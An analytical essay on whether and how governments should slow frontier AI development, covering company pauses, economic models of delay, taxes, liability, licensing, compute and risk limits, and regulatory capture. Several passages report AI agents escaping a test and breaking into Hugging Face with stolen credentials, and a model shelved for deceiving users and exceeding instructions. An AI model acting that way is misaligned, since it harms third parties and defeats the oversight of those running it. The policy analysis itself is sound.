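Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Congress had enacted no exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, and the companies were still asking for one in October. Sacks's reply and the administration's position leave companies free to slow down separately, which achieves little, but don't assure them that they may slow down together. This is sound policy for most industries, because customers gain when rivals can't agree to compete less. It fails when speed mainly endangers people other than the customers.

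### Has anyone actually slowed down?

OpenAI has the best claim to have slowed down without state intervention. It paused training twice, dropped one release and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But the replacement for the dropped model came out about a month after the original was due. Outsiders also can't tell from an announced pause how many training runs stopped, or whether the researchers worked on something else.

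Anthropic's spending shows no sign of a slowdown. The company paid high prices for extra computing power in the quarter when Amodei published his essay. In October it told investors that it might soon see the acceleration he had wanted to slow, and in November it released another flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers and do safety research, so the spending alone doesn't prove that it was racing. Alphabet still expects to raise its capital spending by half in 2027.

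Investors do not seem to have expected a costly slowdown either. They bought record amounts of Anthropic's shares in November, two months after its chief executive said publicly that the whole industry must slow down.

Development might still have been faster without the pauses. A company can slow down compared with its own plans and still advance faster than it did a year earlier. Measuring the difference would require records of those plans, including the training runs that the company postponed. Embedded evaluators could collect such records. Until they publish some, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that companies delayed particular models by weeks or a few months.

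### Caution, profit or fear of the courts

The delays that did happen have more than one plausible explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had ordinary legal reasons to stop training. Its software had used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems, and Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police. Any company, even one that had never worried about the long-term dangers of AI, would investigate before risking a second offence.

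Commercial caution could also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses won't pay much for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. As in Tsoy's example of the travel agencies, a company has good reason to prevent errors that cost its customers money. Jain's explanation may be sincere, but alignment and product quality overlap here, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that sold well.

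The limited release of Mythos Preview is harder to explain in this way. Anthropic kept back a product that many customers wanted, before any misuse was known, to protect people who mostly had no contract with the company. The company did gain publicity, and because computing power was scarce, it may have been unable to serve everyone anyway. The two-month wait was also short enough to cost it little. Still, the limited release is the best example from 2026 of a company limiting a danger to outsiders without being forced to.

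Even a purely selfish company might want a joint slowdown. In the patent-race example, both firms gained from agreeing on a speed although there was no danger. That is why critics such as the investor Chamath Palihapitiya could read Amodei's essay as an attempt to concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as having the advantage that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

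However, an agreement among four American companies would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, whose models are only months behind. If the Americans slowed down together, their customers could soon find a Chinese model that was nearly as good and much cheaper. The agreement would stay profitable for long only if something also held back the Chinese companies. Anthropic does want to hold them back. After the essay, Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. In the same statement, she asked for a national law that would let the government test frontier models and block unsafe ones, including Anthropic's own. Asking for such a law would be a considerable risk for a company that cared only about protecting its market position, although an established developer could afford the testing more easily than a newcomer.

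The executives' motives matter mainly for predicting how far their restraint will go. Lawsuits and lost customers discourage failures that happen soon and that people can trace to one company. They do much less to prevent a danger that builds up across the industry, or one that a company's own customers never notice. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its agents had escaped.

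## Must the state act before the dangers are known?

Governments, like OpenAI, tend to act after an accident, because that is when voters and legislators start to believe in the danger. By then the technology may be too well established for governments to control.

David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can change a new technology's course cheaply but doesn't know what to change. Once the harm is obvious, the government knows what to do, but doing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge used the motor car as an example. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood how traffic would harm cities and people's lungs, millions needed a car to get to work.

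### Why control gets harder

A government needs a higher tax to close a factory than to prevent its construction, because the owner can't recover money already spent. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and its owner wants a return of 10 percent, or $100 million a year. If the owner expects to earn $120 million a year after running costs, a yearly tax of $25 million is enough to prevent construction. Once the factory exists, the owner does better to keep it open until the tax reaches $120 million, nearly five times as much. AI developers have already bought or leased much of their computing power years ahead, which puts them in the same position as the owner of a finished factory.

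Users also come to depend on a technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" if no group, however motivated, has the knowledge and resources to undo it. Even ordinary products can cause such a change. Once schools have built their teaching around chatbots, they may be unable to give the chatbots up even if pupils learn less.

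In the 1980s, the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur studied technical lock-in, in which a design stays dominant because so many people already use it. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, which survived because typists had learned it and offices bought machines they could use. Arthur modelled technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose a risky design is worth 10 to its first users and gains 1 with every million users, while a safer design starts at 4 but gains 3. If each had more than three million users, the safer design would be worth more. But newcomers compare 10 with 4 and choose the risky design, which raises its value and widens the gap.

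A government could pay people to choose the safer design. If it starts at once, it must pay 6 to each of the first million users and 3 to each of the second million, a total of 9 million. If it waits until the risky design has ten million users, newcomers get 20 from that design, and the government must pay 51 million before the safer one can compete. The example assumes that the government knows which design is safer. It is hard to establish which design is better even for keyboards, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that there was little good evidence that any layout was better than QWERTY.

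A successful industry can also use its profits to lobby against limits, and its workers, customers and shareholders have their own reasons to oppose them. The people whom a rule would protect often don't know yet that they are in danger. In a new technology's early years, though, the stronger lobby can be the owners of an older technology, who press for strict rules on the newcomer.

It is probably too late to withdraw today's chatbots, but the more dangerous systems that developers expect in the next few years have no users yet. A rule covering only future models would meet less public resistance, although investors have already paid for many of the data centres those models will need.

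### What waiting is worth

A small example shows when it makes sense to hold back a technology that would probably do good. Suppose people could use the technology for two periods. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe, with a benefit of 10 per period, and a 20 percent chance of being harmful, with a loss of 30 per period. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe.

If everyone adopts the technology now and can't withdraw it later, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in total. If they wait, they get nothing in the first period and adopt it in the second only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The expected gain from waiting is twice as large, even though adopting now is better than never adopting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

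The answer changes if people can withdraw the technology, or if they can learn about the danger only by using it.

| | Can withdraw it later | Can't withdraw it, but learn by waiting | Can't withdraw it, and learn only from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopt everywhere now** | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| **Wait one period** | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| **Try it in a tenth of places first** | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

People who disagree about when to regulate often disagree about which column applies. The limited trial is clearly the best choice in the third column. It is not the best in the first two, but it comes close in the second. This makes it attractive to a government that doesn't know how people will learn about the danger. In the second column, waiting is better than adopting everywhere only if the chance of harm is above one in seven.

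### Waiting in a whole economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. An industry that has switched by then may be unable to switch back, and the damage grows with how capable the technology has become.

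In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is still to come. That chance falls to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40.

Let A be an industry's yearly output with the old technology and B its output with the new one. Simplified to fit the example, their rule is that the industry should switch once

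B − A > μλη × [A/(r − a) + (δ − 1)B/(r − b)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the damage, minus what the new technology still produces. Here a and b are the growth rates of the two technologies, r is the interest rate, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the industry's output. The factor in front is the yearly chance of getting stuck, which is the product of the current probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would then arrive (λ) and the chance that the industry can't switch back (η).

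Acemoglu and Lensman set the interest rate at 4 percent, the old technology's growth at 2 percent and the chance of being stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the industry. Their formula then gives these dates:

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industries should switch | year 18 | year 9 |
| Last industries should switch | year 43 | year 59 |
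| Last industries do switch, if firms decide | year 31 | year 40 |

The most dangerous industries should wait longer to adopt a technology that grows faster. Faster growth increases the damage from a disaster as well as the benefits, and a few years' delay takes away little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

Private firms switch too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. The last row assumes that a firm counts the square root of the total damage, so if the damage is four times its output, it counts only damage equal to twice its output. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might be among the first to adopt AI because it could profit from disinformation that does great harm to a democracy. A single tax rate for every industry can't correct that order, but a government can let low-risk industries go ahead and make high-risk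 ones wait.

The long waits depend partly on assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started 50 percent better and grew at 2.6 percent, then by the same formula about 12 percent of industries would switch at once and the last would switch in year 29. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast no matter how many industries switch, as in the middle column of the two-period example. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more.

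Their model is about using a technology, while much of the fear about AI is about developing it. Delaying the use of AI in hospitals would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping during a test. But waiting has option value in development too, if a mistake there would be just as hard to undo.

### Precaution or permission?

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids anything that might endanger the public until its promoters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock (2026) object in *Radical Optionality* that this would rule out every revolutionary technology and that it ignores the harm a ban can do. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of a rule against those of having none. Some scholars apply the principle to dangers such as human extinction because they consider the possible loss infinite. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might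 also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible benefit is just as large.

The American policy writer Adam Thierer prefers the opposite approach, which he calls permissionless innovation. Developers may try whatever existing law allows, while the government enforces that law and encourages voluntary standards. This works well when mistakes are small and correctable. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would extend it to private nuclear weapons, and they think its supporters usually doubt that AI will ever be that powerful.

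Legislators who act early often guess wrong. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. An early rule is also hard to remove, because officials and companies organise their work around it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. They consider the 2023 letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had since done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The claim about harm is weaker now, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks after they wrote this. The point about learning still holds, and Amodei made a similar argument in September when he said that researchers could not have made good use of a pause in 2023.

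Instead of setting rules early, the state could also make companies pay for harm after it happens. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations such liability works better than restrictions set in advance. A court can look at what went wrong instead of having to imagine it, as a legislator does. But a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue or to collect damages.

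### What delay costs

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much risk of human extinction economic growth could justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. For them, the risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent they gain. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent and they should stop using the AI immediately.

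At a yearly risk of 1 percent, they should stop once they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to well-being. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, they should continue for 40 years. They would then consume 55 times as much, but would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off faster, which Jones thinks is more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

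A second model treats the danger as a single gamble. With the more realistic assumptions about well-being, people should accept at most a 2 to 5 percent risk of extinction in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to between 3 and 7 percent. But if AI also halves death rates, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to between 26 and 29 percent.

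In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts with the possibility that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, could stop them from ageing. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, and without ageing that could become 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

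Launching immediately may still be worse than launching later, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Waiting has its own cost, since people keep dying of other causes before the launch. Bostrom's model assumes that one person in 40 does so each year, which is about three times the actual rate, so it exaggerates the cost of a short delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following best delays when future years of life count as much as present ones:

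| Risk if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 5% | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it is still about 19 percent after the recommended 9.4 years. Most people would probably refuse such a gamble on behalf of everyone alive. Bostrom's calculation favours it because it counts only years of life for people who already exist, and leaves out the future generations who would never be born after an extinction. Bostrom says that a full judgement must consider more, and that the results alone don't support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds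 that abhorrent.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that pausing too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Computing hardware could also keep improving during a long pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

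A late pause would be the hardest for competing companies to keep, because they would have to stop just before they could sell the most valuable product they had ever made, with rivals only months behind. Even a government that accepted Bostrom's advice would therefore need to secure in advance the power to stop all of them.

### How Amodei changed his mind

In June 2026, three months before he asked for a slowdown, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he now wanted binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. The company therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California, New York and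 Illinois passed such laws with Anthropic's support.

Amodei had seen the problem with early rules in Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, the minor ones could take up 95 percent of the work, while the list omitted some of the biggest dangers. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy.

The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that transparency alone was no longer enough. He proposed that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought that stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials,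 might become necessary but that it was too soon to write them.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That accusation is a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but Amodei's account of the timing is plausible, because rules written in 2023 would probably have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

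His example also shows how little time a government has if it waits for evidence. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. If a law takes three years and clear evidence appears one year before serious harm, a government that waits for the evidence will be two years late. It can avoid this only by preparing the law beforehand or finding a faster way to make rules.

### Rules that can change

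Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit that a regulator adjusts as it learns. The limit sets how far a company may expand a technology in each period, such as to a tenth of places in the trial in the two-period example. They assume that the company is more eager than society to go ahead, because it receives more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If even such a company chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks, so its caution helps society too. They prove that such a limit guarantees the best result in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. But their model has only one company and a regulator that can enforce the limit, and it doesn't include a way for a government to measure the speed of AI.

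A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a technology crosses a threshold, but it is hard to choose a threshold that stays meaningful. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run, Winter and Bullock note, apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, only another law could have changed the $100 million figure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster but gives more power to unelected officials.

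A threshold based on tests of dangerous behaviour would go out of date more slowly than one based on cost, but test results can mislead. Bostrom illustrates this with a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would pass five such tests in a row 59 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would do so 33 percent of the time. A regulator could therefore learn little from a perfect record about which of the two systems it had.

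An expiry date protects against a different mistake, keeping a rule after the reason for it has gone. The law lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it, so its supporters have to show that the danger is still there. Legislatures do not always use this chance to reconsider. The US Congress let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it made permanent most of the surveillance powers it had passed with an expiry date after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a technology race, a fixed date also lets companies spend the pause preparing to go faster when it ends. Tying the review date to the results of safety research would reduce this problem, if someone independent judged the results.

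Winter and Bullock would put most of the early effort into preparation. They want governments to require confidential reports from AI developers, arrange independent audits, protect employees who report dangers, and recruit experts before deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. Such measures need not slow development. An abandoned American reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock think almost any amount would be worth spending because so much depends on the outcome.

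Preparation of this kind addresses only the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. While the government learns more, companies sign more contracts, users grow more dependent and the industry's lobby gets richer. To keep a later slowdown feasible, a government would also have to pass a law in advance that lets it order one, and warn investors that it might do so. Companies could then write contracts for computing power that allow for a pause, instead of promising to pay for capacity even if they are barred from using it.

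## Which state measures would slow a race, and how?

A government with the legal power to slow a race can reduce the reward for winning, make speed more expensive, charge developers for the harm they cause, or forbid them to proceed without permission. Some of these methods delay research, while others delay only the sale of its results. The difference matters when an accident can happen inside a laboratory, as one did at OpenAI in July 2026.

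| Measure | What the state must measure | Easiest way round it | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the prize | Income from the new product | Book the income abroad | Research |
| Tax on profit after all costs | Profit | Book the profit abroad | Almost nothing |
| Tax on compute | Computing used for research | Train abroad, or find better algorithms | Research |
| Liability | Harm, and who caused it | Own too little to pay | Whatever might lead to a lawsuit |
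| Approval before release | Dangerous abilities | Use the model in-house | Mainly release |
| Cap on compute | Number of calculations | Find better algorithms | Research |
| Cap on risk | Chance of a catastrophe | Persuade the assessors | Research and release |
| Second prize | Who came close | Settle for second | Research, unless newcomers join |
| Public ownership | The state's own project | Move to another country | Whatever the owner decides |

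### Three taxes on the same race

In the earlier example, two firms race for a prize worth 1, and the discovery takes 0.73 years on average. Suppose the government takes half the prize and doesn't let the winner deduct its research costs, so the firms are racing for 0.5. Each cuts its speed from 0.68 to 0.35, and the expected wait nearly doubles to 1.44 years. The government would have to take 72 percent of the prize to slow each firm to 0.20, the speed they would have agreed on.

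A 50 percent tax on profit after all costs does not change how fast the firms race. The government takes half the winner's prize but also, through deductions, pays half of what both firms spend on research. In the formula for the value of a firm's position, (hV − c(h))/(r + H), the prize V and the research cost c(h) both halve. Every speed is worth half as much as before, so the best speed is still 0.68.

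A tax on research spending that doubles the cost of working at any given speed slows firms exactly as much as halving the prize, because their choice of speed depends on the ratio of the prize to the cost. But the tax takes far less money from them. The three taxes compare as follows for a $10 billion prize, with future sums discounted to the present.

| | Expected wait | Loss to the two firms together | Tax revenue |
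|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.73 years | – | – |
| Half the prize, no deductions | 1.44 years | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Half of profit after all costs | 0.73 years | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Tax equal to research spending | 1.44 years | $0.3 billion | $1.6 billion |

The tax on research costs the firms little because it slows both of them. They save about as much on research as they pay in tax, so their only loss is the delay in getting the prize.

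A government that mainly wants money should therefore tax profit after costs, while one that mainly wants to slow the race should tax research or its main input, which in AI is compute. But companies also use the same chips to serve customers, so inspectors would have to find out what each company was using them for.

In practice, profit taxes fall between the first two kinds. A start-up that loses the race has no profits from which to deduct its costs, and governments seldom pay it what the deduction would have saved. Alphabet, however, can deduct the cost of a failed AI project from its advertising profits. An ordinary profit tax may therefore discourage a start-up while hardly changing Alphabet's speed.

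### Paying for the damage

Under liability rules, the state doesn't have to predict the danger, but victims have to prove who caused their loss. Developers who expect to pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to be careful in research as well as in what they sell.

The method fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It will not spend $20 billion to remove the danger, even though society as a whole would benefit. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The problem is severe for AI developers because most of their market value rests on hopes of future profit, and that value would probably vanish in the catastrophe that led to the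 claims.

Compulsory insurance would help with large but ordinary disasters. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also argues for it in a comment, because Hugging Face, the main victim of OpenAI's escaped agents, has since agreed to a takeover by Nvidia and is unlikely to sue. The same reader mentions a proposal by Trout, Kvist and Dattani for an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly and that would also enforce safety standards. Insurers charge premiums in advance, so a reckless company would pay for its recklessness before anything went wrong. But the insurer would need to estimate the risk, and no insurer could cover the losses from a disaster that ended civilisation.

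In Gan's model, even perfect liability reduces the danger less than a common rule does, because competitors would still race for the prize.

For everyday harms, it may not matter much which company has to pay. Tsoy first assumes that only the businesses using an AI model pay for its mistakes, then makes the supplier liable too and gets similar results. Even without liability, the supplier has some reason to make its model safer, because it bargains with those businesses over its fee and a safer model is worth more to them. Minimum safety standards do raise spending on safety in Tsoy's model, though strict ones may slow the use of AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

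### Permission to release

Approval before release is the measure with the most industry support. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI had published a similar plan in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan wouldn't let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, block a model. CAISI would have to examine each one, but if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Under such a law, cutting CAISI's budget would be enough to make the test meaningless.

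Even a real power to block releases would do little to slow research. In the two-firm example, a year-long approval process would delay the prize by a year, making it worth about 5 percent less at 5 percent interest. This would slow the firms enough to delay the discovery by only two weeks, although customers would wait an extra year for it. The approval process would slow research more if rivals used that year to catch up and then shared the market.

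Delaying the sale of a medicine is enough to protect the public if the medicine harms only the people who take it. But an AI model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did, and developers use their newest models in-house to build the next ones. A company that couldn't sell a model for a year could still use it for research in the meantime.

The remedy is to require permission earlier. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a licence for any training run that uses more than 10^25 calculations, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-4 took in 2023. Applicants would have to show plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut the system down. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. This requirement would cover accidents like OpenAI's own, though the company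 was still working out what the documents should contain.

### Limits on compute and research

The simplest way to slow development directly is to limit the computation used to train and run a model. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) proposed hard limits on the total computation used in training and on the speed at which a finished model runs, with security features in the chips to verify compliance. Companies would find it hard to hide the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the manufacturers know their customers.

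A fixed limit on computing would restrict developers less every year, because they could do more with the permitted amount. Aguirre notes that a developer needs far less computing if it starts from an existing model, and better algorithms reduce the amount further. A government would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would cover computers that a university can afford.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, suggests controlling how companies use their compute instead of how much they have. At least 70 percent would go to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. That is a tenth of the share that racing laboratories use in Gan's model. Auditors inside the companies would check how the compute is used.

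A company could disguise ordinary research as safety research, since the two overlap. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code of their safety work. Any company that used its safety share to improve its products would then pay for all of the research and give its rivals the benefit. But researchers might avoid testing the company's best models, for fear of revealing how they work. The plan would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules had proved workable.

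Their alternative is a time lag. Companies could use AI for AI research only if that AI had finished training at least nine months earlier, so a model completed in January couldn't help design its successor until October. The rule would slow developers a great deal only if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is also when the danger is greatest. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve itself could therefore accept the same rule. It would need a precise definition of when training ends, because developers can keep improving a model after they start using it.

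Lifland and colleagues believe that the American government could impose such limits almost immediately. A reader replied on the blog that no existing law mentions training runs or shares of compute, and that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both may be right, since Congress tends to act quickly only after a disaster.

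### A limit on risk itself

Compute and speed are only rough guides to danger. The last option in *How to pace the US frontier* limits the danger directly. A company may operate only if independent assessors judge that its monthly chance of creating an existential catastrophe is below a set limit, such as 1 percent. The assessors would have the same access as employees. They would forecast the risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

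The company would give them a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. *Affirmative safety* (2024) described an earlier form of the scheme, in which developers have to prove that their risks are below the regulator's limit, so a lack of evidence counts against them. The evidence could come from how a model behaves, what researchers can see of its internal workings, and how it was trained.

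Such a limit is attractive because a company can meet it by becoming safer instead of slower. It might choose a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, knowing that its rivals face the same limit. A company with a strong safety case could go ahead at full speed, which a cap on compute would not allow.

A limit of one percent a month on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is frightening, because if three companies each run that risk, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 40 percent after 17 months. Lifland and colleagues chose the figure because they assume a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover if AI development proceeds at full speed, and think that the United States, acting alone, could reduce it only to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. They compare their limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic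 failure per flight hour.

Nobody knows how to measure a 1 percent risk of this kind. An aircraft engineer can count past failures of a part, but the catastrophe in an AI safety case has never happened. OpenAI calls safety cases a goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that research on AI safety cases has misunderstood some of the methods that older industries use.

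In November the AI Futures Project published a paper attacking the idea, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover compares safety-case-based pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Westover also expects companies to talk uncertain assessors into passing dangerous models, which would then have official approval. Part of the criticism concerns schemes that only block releases, whereas Lifland and colleagues' version covers everything a company does. But the point about uncertain assessors applies to both. An assessor who thinks the risk is 1.5 percent instead of 0.9 can't prove it in court, whereas an inspector could prove that a company used 12 percent of its compute for research instead of 5.

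Lifland and colleagues admit that the same vagueness would help a government punish a company it disliked. Crude limits on compute or on the use of new models are therefore the better place to start, even though they will sometimes delay safe research.

### Subsidies and second prizes

A government could also pay developers to be careful, for instance with cheap compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious competitor often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

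The two-firm example suggests a reason. If the government halves the more careful firm's research costs, that firm raises its speed from 0.68 to 1.16, and its rival, to avoid losing, speeds up to 0.76. The careful firm's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, but the expected wait falls from nearly nine months to about six. If the firm is only slightly more careful than its rival, its better chance of winning won't make up for the extra haste. A subsidy for safety work alone avoids some of this problem, although racing laboratories in Gan's model sped up even in response to compulsory safety spending.

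In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) recommended using the state's power as a customer. Naudé explains in the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI* that a government could promise to buy a system that comes close to the winning one. A developer that finished second would then not lose everything, and the government could attach safety conditions to the purchase.

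Suppose the winner in the two-firm example still gets $10 billion and the government pays the loser $4 billion. Each firm slows from 0.68 to 0.44, and the expected wait rises from 0.73 to 1.13 years. But the payment also raises the value of a place in the race from $3.2 billion to $5.6 billion. That will attract newcomers, and more rivals make the discovery come sooner. Naudé and Dimitri found a similar drawback in their own model, where an intermediate prize makes it more likely that somebody builds the dominant AGI. They concluded that public control would become more urgent. For a prize as large as Anthropic's market value, paying the loser 40 percent of the prize would also cost taxpayers $600 billion.

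Naudé also proposes taxing the inventor of a super-intelligent AI more heavily the less friendly the AI is, up to a rate that amounts to nationalisation. The threat of this tax might make developers more careful. The tax would work only if officials could measure friendliness and a hostile super-intelligence didn't prevent them from collecting it.

### Public ownership

A single owner of both firms in the example would run them at the speed the firms would have agreed on. A state that took over all its AI companies could likewise end their commercial race without having to catch anyone cheating. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes internal safeguards such a project might adopt: stopping development when risks cross a set threshold, letting both engineers and leaders call an emergency pause, and giving employees protected ways to object.

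State ownership could restrain a race very effectively, but only if the government wanted to restrain it. It removes the rivalry between companies in one country but not the rivalry between countries. The American and Soviet nuclear weapons programmes both belonged to the state, and they still raced each other. A government that built the most powerful AI would also have to inspect itself, and whoever controlled the government would control the AI. Researchers who disliked this could leave for a country with private laboratories.

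### Would the companies write their own rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it mainly serves their interests. A rule that raises prices by a few dollars can be worth billions to the firms, so they hire lobbyists, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. According to Stigler, established firms most want control over newcomers. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline onto the main routes since its creation in 1938.

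Critics make the same charge against AI rules. An approval costing $100 million would hardly affect Anthropic, but it would take half the income of a start-up that brings in $200 million a year. The large companies also know most about testing and therefore tend to design the tests. Microsoft wants governments to bring the industry's expertise "into implementation from the start, while retaining authority over requirements." This is sensible advice, but regulatory capture usually begins with this kind of involvement.

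Supporters of regulation reply that a threshold can exempt small firms. Under ControlAI's proposal, a company that never trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations would need no training licence. This resolves most of the complaint about costs, but it also exempts any small developer that can build something dangerous below the threshold. Rules based on shares of a company's compute burden large and small companies in proportion, but they favour the company that already has the most chips, because 5 percent of a large stock supports more research than 5 percent of a small one.

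A threshold doesn't stop large companies from influencing the tests they have to pass. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to eventually assign an auditor to each area of risk, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Companies can also play governments off against one another. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that countries use their rules to promote their own industries. Companies can exploit differences between these rules, but harmonising them would give companies a single set to influence.

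Incumbents may profit even from a joint speed limit that works, because it saves them the cost of racing. Their support doesn't prove that the limit is a sham. A government that objected to the extra profit could take it by taxing profit after costs. This wouldn't change the speed, because the regulator would already have set it.

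## Has domestic regulation slowed profitable technologies before?

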